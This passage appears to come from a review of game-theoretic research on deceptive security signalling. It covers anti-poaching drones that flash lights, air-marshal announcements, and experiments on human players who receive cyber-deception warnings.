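Conservation groups in South Africa use drones with thermal cameras to look for poachers at night. The drones can also flash their lights to suggest that a ranger is nearby. *To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) models the possibility that the camera misses the poacher and the possibility that the poacher misses the light.

If a drone detects a poacher, a ranger at a neighbouring site goes there. If neither drones nor rangers detect anyone, each ranger still moves to a neighbouring site chosen in advance, which may be one where a drone has seen nothing. The poacher doesn't know whether the drone has seen him, so the defender can also flash the drone's lights when it hasn't seen him.

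Bondi and colleagues compared this plan with one that assumed no errors, using random networks with ten sites, three drones and one ranger. As the chance that a camera missed a poacher rose from 0 to 90%, the defender's utility fell by 12% if she planned for the errors and by 210% if she ignored them. When she ignored them, poachers took advantage by going where the drones were. They chose a site with a drone 68% of the time, compared with 19% when she planned for errors.

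Missed lights did less damage in these tests. As they became more common, the defender's utility fell by 1% if the defender planned for them and by 18% if not. But Bondi and colleagues prove that in other games, ignoring missed signals can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The loss arises because the attacker sometimes attacks after a warning he missed. In the flight example, if he fails to hear 30% of the announcements, the defender gets −0.335 instead of −0.20.

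The researchers also simulated a real park, with three drones that missed 30% of poachers. A defender who ignored the errors did worse than one with no drones. In the random networks, adding drones was better than adding a ranger when the drones missed 30% of poachers, but worse when they missed 80%. These tests all assume that poachers know the error rates and respond rationally.

### Why should the attacker believe her?

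On the day of the flight, the defender would prefer to break her commitment. If the flight is unguarded, she always wants the captain to announce a marshal. If it is guarded, she would rather the captain stay silent, because a capture is worth 1 to her. But if she followed these preferences, a warning would mean that the flight was unguarded, and an attacker who understood this would strike after every warning.

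Xu and colleagues argue that the defender will keep her commitment, since attackers would otherwise stop trusting the signals. This is more convincing for an agency that sends thousands of warnings than for one that faces a single attack. Even with thousands of warnings, attackers can't easily check whether she has kept it. A false warning doesn't prove that she broke her commitment, because half of the warnings are supposed to be false. If the captain announced a marshal on every flight, 45% of the announcements would be true instead of 50%, and an observer would need to check about 400 of them to detect the difference reliably. Rabinovich and colleagues suggest keeping a log of deployments and statements that anyone can verify afterwards.

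Without commitment, the defender's gain from signaling can disappear. In one case in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), the defender's best plan is to pay to send a signal only if she is a "high" type, but without commitment a "low" type would gain by copying it. *Deception by Design* (2015) models defensive signals as cheap talk, messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. The outcome can then be truthful, deceptive or somewhere in between.

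Cheap talk can still help the defender in some games. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models a defender who signals how well she can retaliate against a cyberattack but can't be sure who attacked her. In some equilibria, noisy signals raise her payoff by deterring attacks, and in another they raise it by encouraging more attacks.

A warning is also weaker when the attacker has a second source of information. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018) describes a signalling game in which a detector gives the receiver evidence of deception. On the flights, suppose the attacker can recognise a marshal 20% of the time. If he hears a warning but recognises nobody, the chance of a marshal falls from 50% to 44%, so he attacks. The defender then gets −0.74, the same as without warnings. If she cuts false warnings from 45% of flights to 36%, the warnings work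 again and she gets −0.38. The better the attacker is at spotting marshals, the fewer false warnings she can send, and if he always spots them she can send none.

### People who ignore warnings

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (2021), Cranford, Tambe and colleagues tested warnings on people recruited online. Each played an employee trying to steal data from one of six computers, two of which were monitored. Players could see the reward, the penalty and the probability of monitoring for each computer. After they chose one, a message sometimes warned them that it was monitored, and they decided whether to continue. They did this 100 times and earned money for their points.

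The warnings followed Xu and colleagues' method. They always appeared on monitored computers and about half the time on the others, so a rational player who obeyed them would attack on a third of the trials.

| Condition | Players | Share of trials with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 98.4% |
| Warnings | 98 | 79.4% |
| Warnings, and players told how often they were false | 96 | 81.1% |

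Warnings clearly reduced attacks, but much less than the theory predicts. The method sets the number of false warnings so that an attack after a warning is worth 0 on average, which means a player who ignored every warning could expect to earn as much as one who obeyed them all. The experiment shows that people don't reliably break ties in the defender's favour, but not that they would ignore warnings when attacking would lose on average.

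Players may also stop paying attention if they see too many warnings. In *Warning Time*, Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues (2019) proposed sending fewer warnings, both true and false, so that a computer without a warning might still be monitored. This hurts the defender against a rational attacker. If the captain made only three quarters of the announcements, she would get −0.31 instead of −0.20.

In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, Cooney, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested three ways of setting warning rates against human players in the same game, and all three beat the method designed for rational attackers. One cut warnings by a quarter on every computer. The other two, which did best, set a separate rate for each computer using machine-learning models trained on 17,786 decisions that players had made after seeing a warning. The one based on a neural network tended to warn more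 often on unattractive computers and less often on attractive ones.

Players attacked more than 96% of the time when they saw no warning, so sending fewer warnings has a drawback. In the last of the four rounds, cutting warnings uniformly did worse than the method for rational attackers, even though players obeyed the warnings more often.

*Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity* (Cranford, Ou and colleagues, 2023) tested unreliable warnings. The researchers adjusted the planned warning rate to allow for errors, then removed 30% of the planned warnings and added false ones to 10% of the cases that should have had none. The 101 players attacked less often than the researchers' model of human memory had predicted, and less often than players in the 2021 experiment.

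Players who were caught without a warning kept attacking when they saw no warning, although the researchers had expected them to become more cautious in those cases. They became more cautious when they did see a warning. This may be because the instructions told players that a computer without a warning was never monitored, which was no longer true. Players who were caught may have blamed their own perception or a fault in the game.
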